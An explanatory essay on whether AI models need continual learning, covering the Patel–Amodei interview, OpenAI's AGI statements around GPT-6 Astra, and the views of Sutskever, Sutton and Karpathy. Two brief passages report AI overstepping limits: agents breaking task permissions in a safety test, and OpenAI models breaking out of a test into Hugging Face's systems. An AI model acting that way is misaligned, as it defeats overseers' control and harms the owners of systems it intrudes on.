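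Patel doubted that this would work. He said context windows had grown from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo and then stayed roughly the same for two years. He overlooked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which passed a million tokens in 2024. He also said users found that models got worse when the text was much longer, which is a serious objection to relying on a window of 100 million tokens.

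Amodei called lengthening the context "an engineering and inference problem", and said models might deteriorate because their developers had trained them on shorter contexts than they later offered to users. Long contexts also take up a lot of memory, because the server stores intermediate results for every token, known as the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new word. At 100 kilobytes per token, one user's conversation would need 100 gigabytes for a million tokens and ten terabytes for 100 million. Engineers can shrink the cache, and Amodei admitted that he no longer followed the details.

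### The editor with six months' experience

Patel used his own video editors as an example. Over many months, they learn what his audience likes, what he likes, and how to make trade-offs. He asked when a model would be able to learn on the job the skill an editor has after six months.

Amodei replied that the country of geniuses would be able to do it by using a computer. The model would watch Patel's previous interviews, read what people wrote about them on Twitter, study the edit history, and ask Patel and his staff questions before doing the work. He thought this was not yet possible partly because models were not reliable enough at operating a computer. He recalled that their scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months.

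In this picture, a period of research at the start replaces most of the six months of practice. Patel objected that computer use was not what had stopped him from handing over work. Many of the jobs involved only text, such as finding the best clips in a transcript, and he still hired people for them. He now rated the models at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, up from the five he had given them for this kind of work in June 2025. But he still could not help them improve over time, as he could with an employee.

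Amodei answered with the example of programming. He didn't think anyone would say that a lack of learning on the job prevented coding agents from doing everything themselves. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and that unfamiliarity with the codebase or the company was not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code.

Patel replied that programming was a special case because a codebase provides "an external scaffold of memory" that already contains much of what a new programmer would have to learn. He thought this was why AI had advanced so quickly in programming, and he did not know how many other jobs had anything like it.

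Amodei took this as support for his view. If reading the codebase was enough, the context window had supplied everything a human programmer needs to learn on the job. A person might spend six months getting to know the code, but "the model just did it in the context".

His answer is correct but incomplete. Reading can replace months of learning if the necessary knowledge is written down and fits in the context window. The remaining question is how many jobs meet those conditions, and tests of long context and stored notes are a better way to find out than an interview. Neither man mentioned that a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while an editor has no such test for whether Patel will like a cut. The history of edits might help, but it would often show what the editor changed without giving the reason. Patel had met the same problem with Claude Code's summaries.

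The list of complaints is weaker evidence than Amodei suggested, because users complain about whatever stops them first. If an agent gets confused after two hours, few people will discover what it fails to learn in six months. Fixing the weaknesses that Greenblatt pointed to in 2025 could make the lack of learning more noticeable.

Patel questioned whether programmers were gaining as much as they thought. He cited a trial in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were in fact about 20 percent less productive. Amodei said that the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous, because the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. Yet he put the overall speed-up from coding models at a fairly modest 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier.

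Anthropic has since published more detailed figures in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The bottleneck was human attention. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This fits Amodei's claim that something other than learning was holding the agents back, though the need for human attention may be connected to how agents learn. Managers stop checking everything an experienced employee does because that employee has learned what they want, and an agent that learned the same way might need less supervision.

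Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro described another of Claude's limits in *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay on whether AI could design its own successors. Axios covered the essay on 4 June in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Clark and Favaro wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remained much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. They added that Anthropic's employees receive more open-ended work as they gain experience, and that the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. If people acquire this judgement through years of work, Clark and Favaro may have been describing part of Patel's problem in different terms.

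Their data also suggest that models can get better at choosing the next step in research without learning on the job. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unproductive direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. By April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic chose moments when the human's decision had room for improvement. But the gain between the two models came from training a new version, as one would expect if Amodei is right.

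Patel was still unpersuaded in August 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he held that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if it had to pass text files from one session to the next. Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to Amodei, and described Patel as "remarkably obsessed with continual learning" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

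### One to three years

At the end of the exchange, Patel asked in what year he would no longer prefer a human editor who had worked with him for six months to an AI that had done the same. Amodei said this would come with the country of geniuses, and guessed one to two years, or "maybe one to three". Counted from February 2026, the wider range runs from early 2027 to early 2029.

He called this a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing". He was 95 to 99 percent sure that it would happen within ten years, but earlier in the same conversation he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent. He left about 5 percent for shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and another 5 percent for the possibility that models would not master tasks whose results are hard to check. The results of an editor's work are largely hard to check, so the lower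 figure seems the better guide to his view. He gave Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* a similar forecast in an interview transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* (2026), saying that the country of geniuses might arrive in one or two years but might take five.

Patel argued that Anthropic's spending did not match this confidence, since a company that expected a country of geniuses so soon should want the largest data centers it could get. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how quickly customers would adopt the technology. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and could in theory reach a trillion dollars by the end of 2027, but the company had to order computing power a year or two in advance. If it bought enough for a trillion dollars in revenue and earned 800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Uncertainty about demand could therefore explain the cautious spending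 even if Amodei believes his forecast, but it also means the spending is not evidence that he does.

### How the two claims fit together

Anthropic can consistently say that continual learning may be unnecessary and that it will probably be solved soon, because existing methods can be good enough even while the company develops better ones. Someone could also accept either claim without the other. Bricken's forecast about white-collar jobs, for example, doesn't depend on a new method of learning. Patel comes close to rejecting both claims.

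Either claim can support the forecast, so Patel would have to rebut both to seriously weaken it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing methods have a 40 percent chance of producing a country of geniuses within three years, and that if they fall short, there is a 50 percent chance that continual learning arrives in time and supplies what is missing. The total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. If a critic then showed that existing methods had only a 10 percent chance, the total would fall to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent.

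This also makes it harder to hold Amodei to account. If Anthropic has not solved continual learning by early 2028, he can say it was never necessary. The forecast about the editor is a better test because it concerns the result, regardless of the method.

The two claims become harder to tell apart when Amodei says how continual learning might come about. His one named example in February was a longer context, which extends the in-context learning he had just described as part of the existing approach. If a model with frozen weights and an enormous context window counts as a solution, a single engineering advance could make both claims true. If a solution has to change the weights, the claims remain separate, and Amodei said almost nothing in the February interview about how Anthropic expected to do that.

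Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who previously worked at Google DeepMind, gave an earlier date than Amodei. Transformer quotes his prediction that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". The gu-log blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* attributes the quote to the podcast No Priors. The likely episode is *The 2026 AI Forecast*, released on 19 December 2025. Douglas also expected robotics to start working much faster than people thought and, according to gu-log, predicted the first test deployments of robots in homes.

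Transformer reported that some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something that others didn't. They may have, but Douglas's wording isn't evidence of it. He didn't say what would count as "satisfying", so whether his prediction came true depends partly on which of the labs' results one accepts. Amodei was more cautious two months later, forecasting a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two.

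### Whether Amodei changed his mind

In the July 2025 answer that included his famous remark that the problem was solvable, Amodei first argued that continual learning might not be needed. He repeated this doubt in his interview with Douthat, published on 12 February 2026, describing himself as "a skeptic" that it was needed, while adding that nobody knew yet. He also suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

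His position did become more ambitious in one respect. In 2025 he said that models without continual learning could transform the economy, though he accepted that people would be able to do some things the models could not. By February 2026 he thought existing methods might be enough for the country of geniuses itself, which he defined as able to carry out tasks lasting weeks on its own. He also gave a date for solving the problem, whereas before he had said only that it was easier than it looked.

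These are extensions of the same view and differ mostly in emphasis. The change in his examples may be more revealing. In 2025 he talked about both longer contexts and ways of updating the weights. In February 2026 he discussed only longer contexts, even though Patel gave him much more time to explain. Anthropic may have come to prefer them, or it may have had a method for updating the weights that he did not want to describe. He had told Kantrowitz that the company didn't say much in public about why Claude was so good at programming, and it would have at least as much reason to keep quiet about such a method.

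## OpenAI's move from a named gap to a claim of AGI

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's new model lacked continual learning and that AGI would have it. Thirteen months later Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters he thought AGI had arrived. The model he was introducing, GPT-6 Astra, takes better notes than its predecessors, but OpenAI did not present it as a model that keeps learning from use.

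### What Altman and Brockman said

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his personal blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. TIME explained the remark using OpenAI's usual definition of AGI, which concerns economic output, so Altman was not promising that the system would learn after release.

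At the GPT-5 press briefing in August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that the model does not continuously learn as it is deployed, and that doing so "feels like AGI" to him. When CNBC asked him about GPT-5 and AGI that week, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). The two views are compatible, but together they make it hard to say what would count as achieving AGI.

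Altman's answers were also inconsistent in 2026. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he said he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs but not a big one. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces the exchange. Continual learning would be an obvious candidate for one of those breakthroughs.

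Shortly before Astra's launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that he nevertheless thought AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would not matter. At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". He called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

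Brockman went further at a closed briefing for reporters on 3 September 2026. He said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). His closing words were "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

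This was a personal opinion. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said the company was not officially calling Astra AGI. According to a report quoted by the technology writer Siegler, when Brockman was asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

The blog TechTrenches notes that until OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract in April 2026, reaching AGI could have let OpenAI stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. An OpenAI executive who announced AGI in 2025 could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars, but by September 2026 the announcement carried little financial risk.

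### What Astra keeps from its work

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new way for the model to keep track of long programming jobs in Codex, the company's coding tool. Earlier models summarised their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes that carry over between context windows, so it doesn't have to repeatedly compress everything into a single summary. It can also search its earlier context windows for details it never wrote down, such as a requirement or a test result. At launch this was an experimental setting, which OpenAI planned to make the default within weeks.

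OpenAI's design addresses the same failure Patel encountered with Claude Code's summaries, but it does so with stored text and search. As described, it doesn't change the model's weights.

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also supports this. It describes training on a large and varied dataset, followed by reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but doesn't mention any updating from use after release.

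OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, is more specific. OpenAI ticked "No" for whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model, and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. OpenAI completed the summary the day before the launch, when Astra had few outside users to learn from, but it states that its disclosures about training data also apply to later releases.

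OpenAI learns from its users by collecting their conversations and training a later model on some of them. This can happen fairly fast, since the newest data in Astra dates from 6 August, four weeks before its release. But filters first remove much of the personal information, and the resulting model goes to every user at once. A correction about when one firm's financial year begins is unlikely to survive this process in a useful form.

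OpenAI does not explicitly say on the launch page or in the training summary that Astra's weights stay fixed after release. It is fairly safe to infer that they do, because a company that had built a model able to update itself safely from use would have every reason to announce that at the top of its launch page.

The same inference applies to dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September. Each has its own cloud computer, handles recurring work and follows up by email or text message. OpenAI writes in an appendix to the system card that dots run on Astra and build on existing abilities. In one safety test, OpenAI gave a dot a series of related office tasks and checked whether it did only what it was allowed to do in each. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten.

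A longer series gives an agent more chances to slip. If the risk were the same in every task, increasing the total from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6 percent to about 14 percent. The actual rate was higher, so the results show no sign that the agent learned its limits as it worked. However, OpenAI did not design the test to measure learning, and the limits often changed between tasks, which would have made them hard for anyone to learn.

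Astra learns very well within a single session, though this does not show that it would retain what it learned a month later. It scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that Astra used its steps more efficiently than people in 96 percent of the levels. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) cautioned that OpenAI had run Astra with its own supporting software, which makes it harder to compare with other companies' models. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark covers only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation.

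### Did OpenAI close the gap, or change its mind about it?

Between Altman's remark at the GPT-5 briefing and Brockman's welcome, OpenAI may have closed the gap Altman named, or it may have changed its definition of AGI. Alternatively, the two men may disagree.

Brockman came closest to claiming the gap had closed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch and published the day after. Ben Thompson of Stratechery suggested that agents had become so useful because they could write things down. He asked whether that was the end state, or whether AGI would be a language model that learns continuously.

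Brockman replied that whether memory has to be "baked into the weights" was a detail. He cared whether the whole system behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt to their needs, using a scratchpad of written notes or some other method. He was surprised by how well the scratchpad worked. Two years earlier, he said, people at OpenAI would have insisted on very long contexts, but notes combined with shorter contexts had gone "unreasonably far".

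Brockman's view is close to that of Vinyals, who preferred a memory like a file system. It differs more from that of Amodei, who named only a longer context as a route to continual learning. Brockman did not say that notes were a complete solution, and he expected further changes in how memory works, though he said the future would show what they were.

Brockman also gave an example that complicates his case. OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing "skills", sets of instructions that show a model how the company likes things done. With Astra, a number of these skills made the results worse, because the model could find better approaches by itself. He compared them to training wheels. The example supports Amodei's argument that broad training can make specific teaching unnecessary. But it is a problem for anyone who wants notes to serve as a system's accumulated experience, since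 someone has to find out which of the old lessons now make results worse.

OpenAI has not shown a model that changes as it works, which is what Altman may have meant in his 2025 remark. If he would have accepted a system that acts as though it remembers, the company has made real progress, at least in programming. Its launch page for Astra includes no measurement of Astra getting better at one job over weeks or months, which is the improvement Patel had asked for.

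There is better evidence that the standard changed. The charter's wording stayed the same, as TechTrenches stresses, but the executives' own tests for AGI did not. Altman's example of something that felt like AGI changed from learning during deployment in 2025 to inventing things in 2026. Brockman still required learning, but from the system around the model rather than the model itself. His position is reasonable and probably more useful to customers, who have no reason to care where a memory is stored, but it also makes the test much easier for a model with frozen weights to pass.

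OpenAI also defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this leaves open which humans, at what, and "using what tools, memory, or other forms of scaffolding?" Altman's and Brockman's remarks differ on the question of memory. Walsh suggested a commercial motive, saying that OpenAI needs to achieve AGI to keep raising funds. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which is a reason to be wary of the announcement, though Altman's dismissal of the term did not help promote it.

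The two executives seem to disagree a little. Brockman said "we're there", whereas Altman said "close, at least". A few days before the launch, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year, according to Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026). This suggests he did not think Astra quite qualified. But they differ only by months, and Brockman told Thompson that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Both men had called AGI a spiritual matter.

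Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for work on reasoning models, had described a more cautious view in a post on X in late November 2025. He wrote that current methods were probably enough for enormous economic effects, but that AGI or superintelligence would probably need more breakthroughs. He said researchers often gave two examples, continual learning and learning from less data. Brown was summarizing what leading researchers at several laboratories believed, so the post is weak evidence about OpenAI's own plans. But it shows that a senior researcher there still treated the gap as unsolved three months after Altman had named it.

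By September 2026 the company's leaders were worrying about alignment and safety instead. Altman told Axios he suspected that progress in these areas would set the pace from then on, and Brockman told Thompson much the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the Astra briefing that the company needed stronger ways to monitor its models, according to Fried. The July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face explains much of this concern, but it is also what one would expect from people who no longer think a missing ability is holding them back.

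### One system, several verdicts

Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a system can do any knowledge work as well as a leading expert and can keep track of a job that lasts several weeks, but forgets everything when the job ends. It is no better on its five hundredth day than on its first, and it makes the same mistakes.

This system doesn't meet Hassabis's definition because it can't keep learning. It would meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI if it were intelligent enough, since he doesn't require learning after training.

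Under OpenAI's charter, whether a system that doesn't learn on the job counts as AGI depends on how much people improve with practice. Suppose the system always performs a job at 80 out of 100, while a new employee starts at 50 and gains five points a month. The employee catches up after six months and then does better if practice can take them to 95, but never catches up if practice stops helping at 75. To outperform people at most economically valuable work, as the charter requires, the system must be better at most of it than people become with experience. Patel and Amodei were arguing over this point when they discussed the video editor.

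Some of the verdicts change if the system has a store of notes that makes it better at its job while its weights stay fixed.

| Whose standard | Expert that never improves | The same expert, improving through notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Not AGI | Doubtful, since he wants the model itself to change |
| Amodei ("powerful AI") | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on how much practice helps people | Qualifies in more jobs |
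| Altman, August 2025 | Not AGI | Not AGI if he meant the weights |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Not AGI | Qualifies |

An expert that doesn't improve fails Brockman's test as well as Altman's. Brockman still requires learning, so his claim about Astra depends on its notes working as well as he thinks they do. Amodei doesn't need that assumption, which is one reason he can be relaxed about whether anyone solves continual learning.

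### A definition that gives memory a tenth of the marks

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors tried to settle such arguments with a scoring system. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 percent of the score. One is long-term memory storage, meaning the ability to keep learning new information.

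GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall, and GPT-5, released two and a half years later, scored 57 percent. The mathematics score rose from 4 points out of 10 to full marks. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, so OpenAI had made no measurable progress on the ability Altman named at the GPT-5 briefing.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are describing a person's whole range of abilities, so a zero for any of them rules out AGI whatever the total. With equal weights, though, a model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90 percent, which makes it sound nearly finished. The equal weights are a choice, and someone who cares mainly about economic output might give memory far more than a tenth of the marks if most jobs take months to learn, or far less if they don't.

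They also consider very long context windows a workaround that hides the lack of lasting memory. By that reasoning, Astra's notes in Codex would score low on storage, however useful they are, although Brockman would count them in full.

One of the co-authors, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, soon joined the argument over Astra. On 6 September the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", and Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agreed with Marcus about Huang, but criticised him for turning to ten requirements from a bet he had made after helping to write a definition of AGI. Forrester thought several of those requirements looked more like superintelligence than AGI.

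## Sutskever, Sutton and Karpathy on why current models lack the right way to learn

In the autumn of 2025, Patel interviewed three researchers who saw problems with how current models learn. Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise far too poorly from their training. Richard Sutton said that they learn from records of what people have done, when they should learn from the results of their own actions. Andrej Karpathy accepted imitating people as a starting point but thought that many other parts of a mind were missing, including continual learning. None of them worked for a large AI company at the time, though Sutskever ran a start-up based on his view and Sutton has since founded one.

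### Sutskever's eager student

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he said that models did very well on hard tests but made mistakes that seemed inconsistent with those scores. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complained about the second.

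Sutskever suspected that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with published benchmarks in mind. He thought models were like a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and that student will probably have the better career. He said the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people."

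Amodei answers this kind of complaint by saying that evolution gives people a head start. Sutskever accepted that for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But he argued that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period." This is a good argument, although mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space.

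Sutskever also thought the term AGI had misled the field by suggesting a finished system that can already do everything. A person isn't an AGI in that sense, he said, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. Such a system might not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter when released, since it could not yet do most jobs.

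Patel repeated his idea that copies of such a learner could pool what they learned. Sutskever called the argument valid but had a strong intuition that things would go differently. He expected companies to specialise, because once one had spent heavily on learning litigation, for example, others would not want to repeat the work to catch up.

Sutskever thought a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out." He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Better models alone therefore can't prove him wrong. Outsiders can't judge his remedy either. Sutskever, whose company SSI had raised $3 billion by then, told Patel that he had many opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances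 made it hard to discuss them.

### Sutton's case for experience

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argues that continual learning requires some way to tell, during ordinary use, whether an action was right. A language model trains on examples of what a person said in a given situation. Nobody supplies such examples once the model is in use, so it has nothing to learn from. Even an unexpected reply from a user does not change the network.

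Patel objected that a model can notice a mistake halfway through a mathematics problem and start again, and that predicting the next token is a prediction about what comes next. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, and that predicting it gives the model no information about how the world will respond. Sutton's claim seems too strong, because training text includes many conversations, and learning to continue them means learning to predict people's responses. But he was right that a released model does not adjust its weights when such a prediction fails.

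In Sutton's alternative, an agent receives a continuous stream of sensations and rewards as it acts. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, so it can check them against what happens and never has to stop learning. Since many rewards come late, the agent also learns a value function, an estimate of how well things are going. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton invented, uses changes in that estimate as feedback:

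δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the estimated value before an action, *V*(*s*′) is the value afterwards, *r* is any immediate reward, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and then raises the estimate to 0.7. With no reward yet and γ = 1, δ is 0.2, and the program can reinforce the capture without waiting for the game to end. Sutton said that a start-up founder learns the same way from signs of progress, years before any payout.

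Patel doubted that such a signal could teach an employee everything about a client's preferences. Sutton answered that the agent also learns from everything it senses, by building a model of what its actions cause.

He argued that this is necessary because of what he calls the big world hypothesis. Employees become useful by getting to know their own small part of the world, and the world is too large for anyone to teach them all of it beforehand. Language models have to put such details in the context window, but in a continual learner, he said, "it just goes into the weights." The hypothesis is a good reason to expect that a system must learn something after release, but it does not show that what it learns should be stored in the weights. Amodei can accept the hypothesis and still expect broad training and a long context to cover the local details.

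Patel also asked why a continual learner could not start out as a language model. Sutton conceded that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad," but he objected on historical grounds. In *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay, he argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of computing power. He told Patel that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get locked into it. That may happen again, but the labs were already increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever had heard that they used more for it than for pre-training.

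### Networks that stop learning

Sutton also has experimental evidence that standard methods fail when learning never stops. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which he co-authored, tested whether networks can keep learning new tasks.

In the first experiment, networks learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. The images came in 1,000 categories, which allowed about half a million pairs, so the researchers could continue for thousands of tasks without making them harder. Networks got up to 88 percent of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

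In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned five new image categories at a time. Its earlier training helped at first but hurt its accuracy after 40 categories. By 100, the network was 5 percent less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same categories.

The third experiment used a simulated robot shaped like an ant, which learned to walk with PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant.

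Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to change each weight, begins with small random weights and then only adjusts them. The new version keeps adding fresh random units in four steps:

1. It rates each unit by its recent activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an average activity of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
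2. It picks a very small share of the lowest-rated units. At a rate of one in 100,000 per step, a layer of 512 units would replace one about every 200 steps.
3. It gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that they don't immediately disturb the network's answers.
4. It protects the new units until they mature, because with outgoing weights of zero they would otherwise be the next to go.

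This method did best on the pairs of images and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the second experiment. With a little L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, it also did best overall on the walking task.

L2 regularisation alone did surprisingly well on the image pairs, where the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. This fits poorly with the claim in the paper's summary that only methods that continually inject diversity can preserve plasticity indefinitely, and better with Lampinen's view that common techniques already reduce the problem a lot. But on the walking task, L2 regularisation made the weights so small that the robot couldn't commit to good behaviour.

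None of these networks was a large language model. The researchers said it was impossible to study such models systematically because a single training run costs millions of dollars.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left John Carmack's Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton as writing that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. That leaves 20 trillionths of a joule per parameter each second, so the agent probably could not update every parameter for each new observation.

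Nichols (2026) reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Hassabis, by contrast, thinks AI may need something like the brain's replay during sleep. Learning without stored data would avoid Bosch's storage problem.

The summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes Sutton as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

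The *Nature* study doesn't show this. It states that loss of plasticity and catastrophic forgetting are different problems. In the experiment with pairs of images, the researchers tested each network on the pair it had just learned. In the experiment that added categories over time, they kept training on the old categories to study plasticity separately from forgetting.

Continual backpropagation might even make forgetting worse, because its ratings of units depend on their recent activity. Suppose a unit's rating keeps 99 percent of its value at each step and the unit stops activating. After 500 steps, the rating will have fallen to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent, of its original value. The unit may still contain most of what the network learned from an earlier task, but the algorithm would rate it as nearly useless.

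Sutton may have had broader ideas in mind. He told Patel that forgetting is simply bad generalisation, since learning about one situation always affects others and an algorithm should make that effect helpful. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of his talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, includes a technique that could help. As well as learning each weight, the system learns a step size for it, which controls how far a training step moves that weight.

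The earlier model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could prevent forgetting. With both weights at 1, the model correctly answers 1 for an old example with inputs 1 and 0. A new example has inputs 1 and 1, and the right answer is 4. With equal step sizes, training raises both weights to 2, which wrongly changes the old answer to 2. If the model has learned to keep *a* almost still, *b* rises to about 3 and both answers are right. But this works only if the network has another way to fit the new example. In the first illustration of forgetting, the new example depended on *a* alone, so protecting *a* would have prevented the model from learning it.

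So "curable" is a plausible prediction, at least for networks with plenty of spare capacity, but not an established result. *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a third party's notes on a talk Sutton gave in August 2025, lists continual learning in deep networks as a problem with no reliable algorithm. A cure alone would not be enough for human-level learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system would also have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

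### Karpathy's decade

In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, the OpenAI founding member compared an AI agent to an intern. He said nobody would hire one yet because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were poor at using computers and had no continual learning. He thought solving all of these problems would take about a decade. When Patel asked why a decade, Karpathy cited some 15 years of watching predictions in the field and said, "it just feels like a decade to me." He gave no separate estimate for continual learning.

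Karpathy disagreed with Sutton about where to start. A zebra can run within minutes of its birth, he argued, so evolution must have built in much that a machine learning from scratch would lack. He called pre-training on human text a "crappy evolution", but said it is the version people know how to carry out. He had learned the need for a head start at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Its random attempts earned too few rewards to learn from. Developers have since had more success with such agents by starting from a language model. This example is a stronger reply to Sutton than the zebra because it compares the same kind of task with and without pre-training.

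Karpathy did agree that something important is missing after training. He called the knowledge in a model's weights "a hazy recollection" and compared the context window to working memory. Patel gave figures for Llama 3, Meta's open model. The 70-billion-parameter version trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per training token. In use, the model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much.

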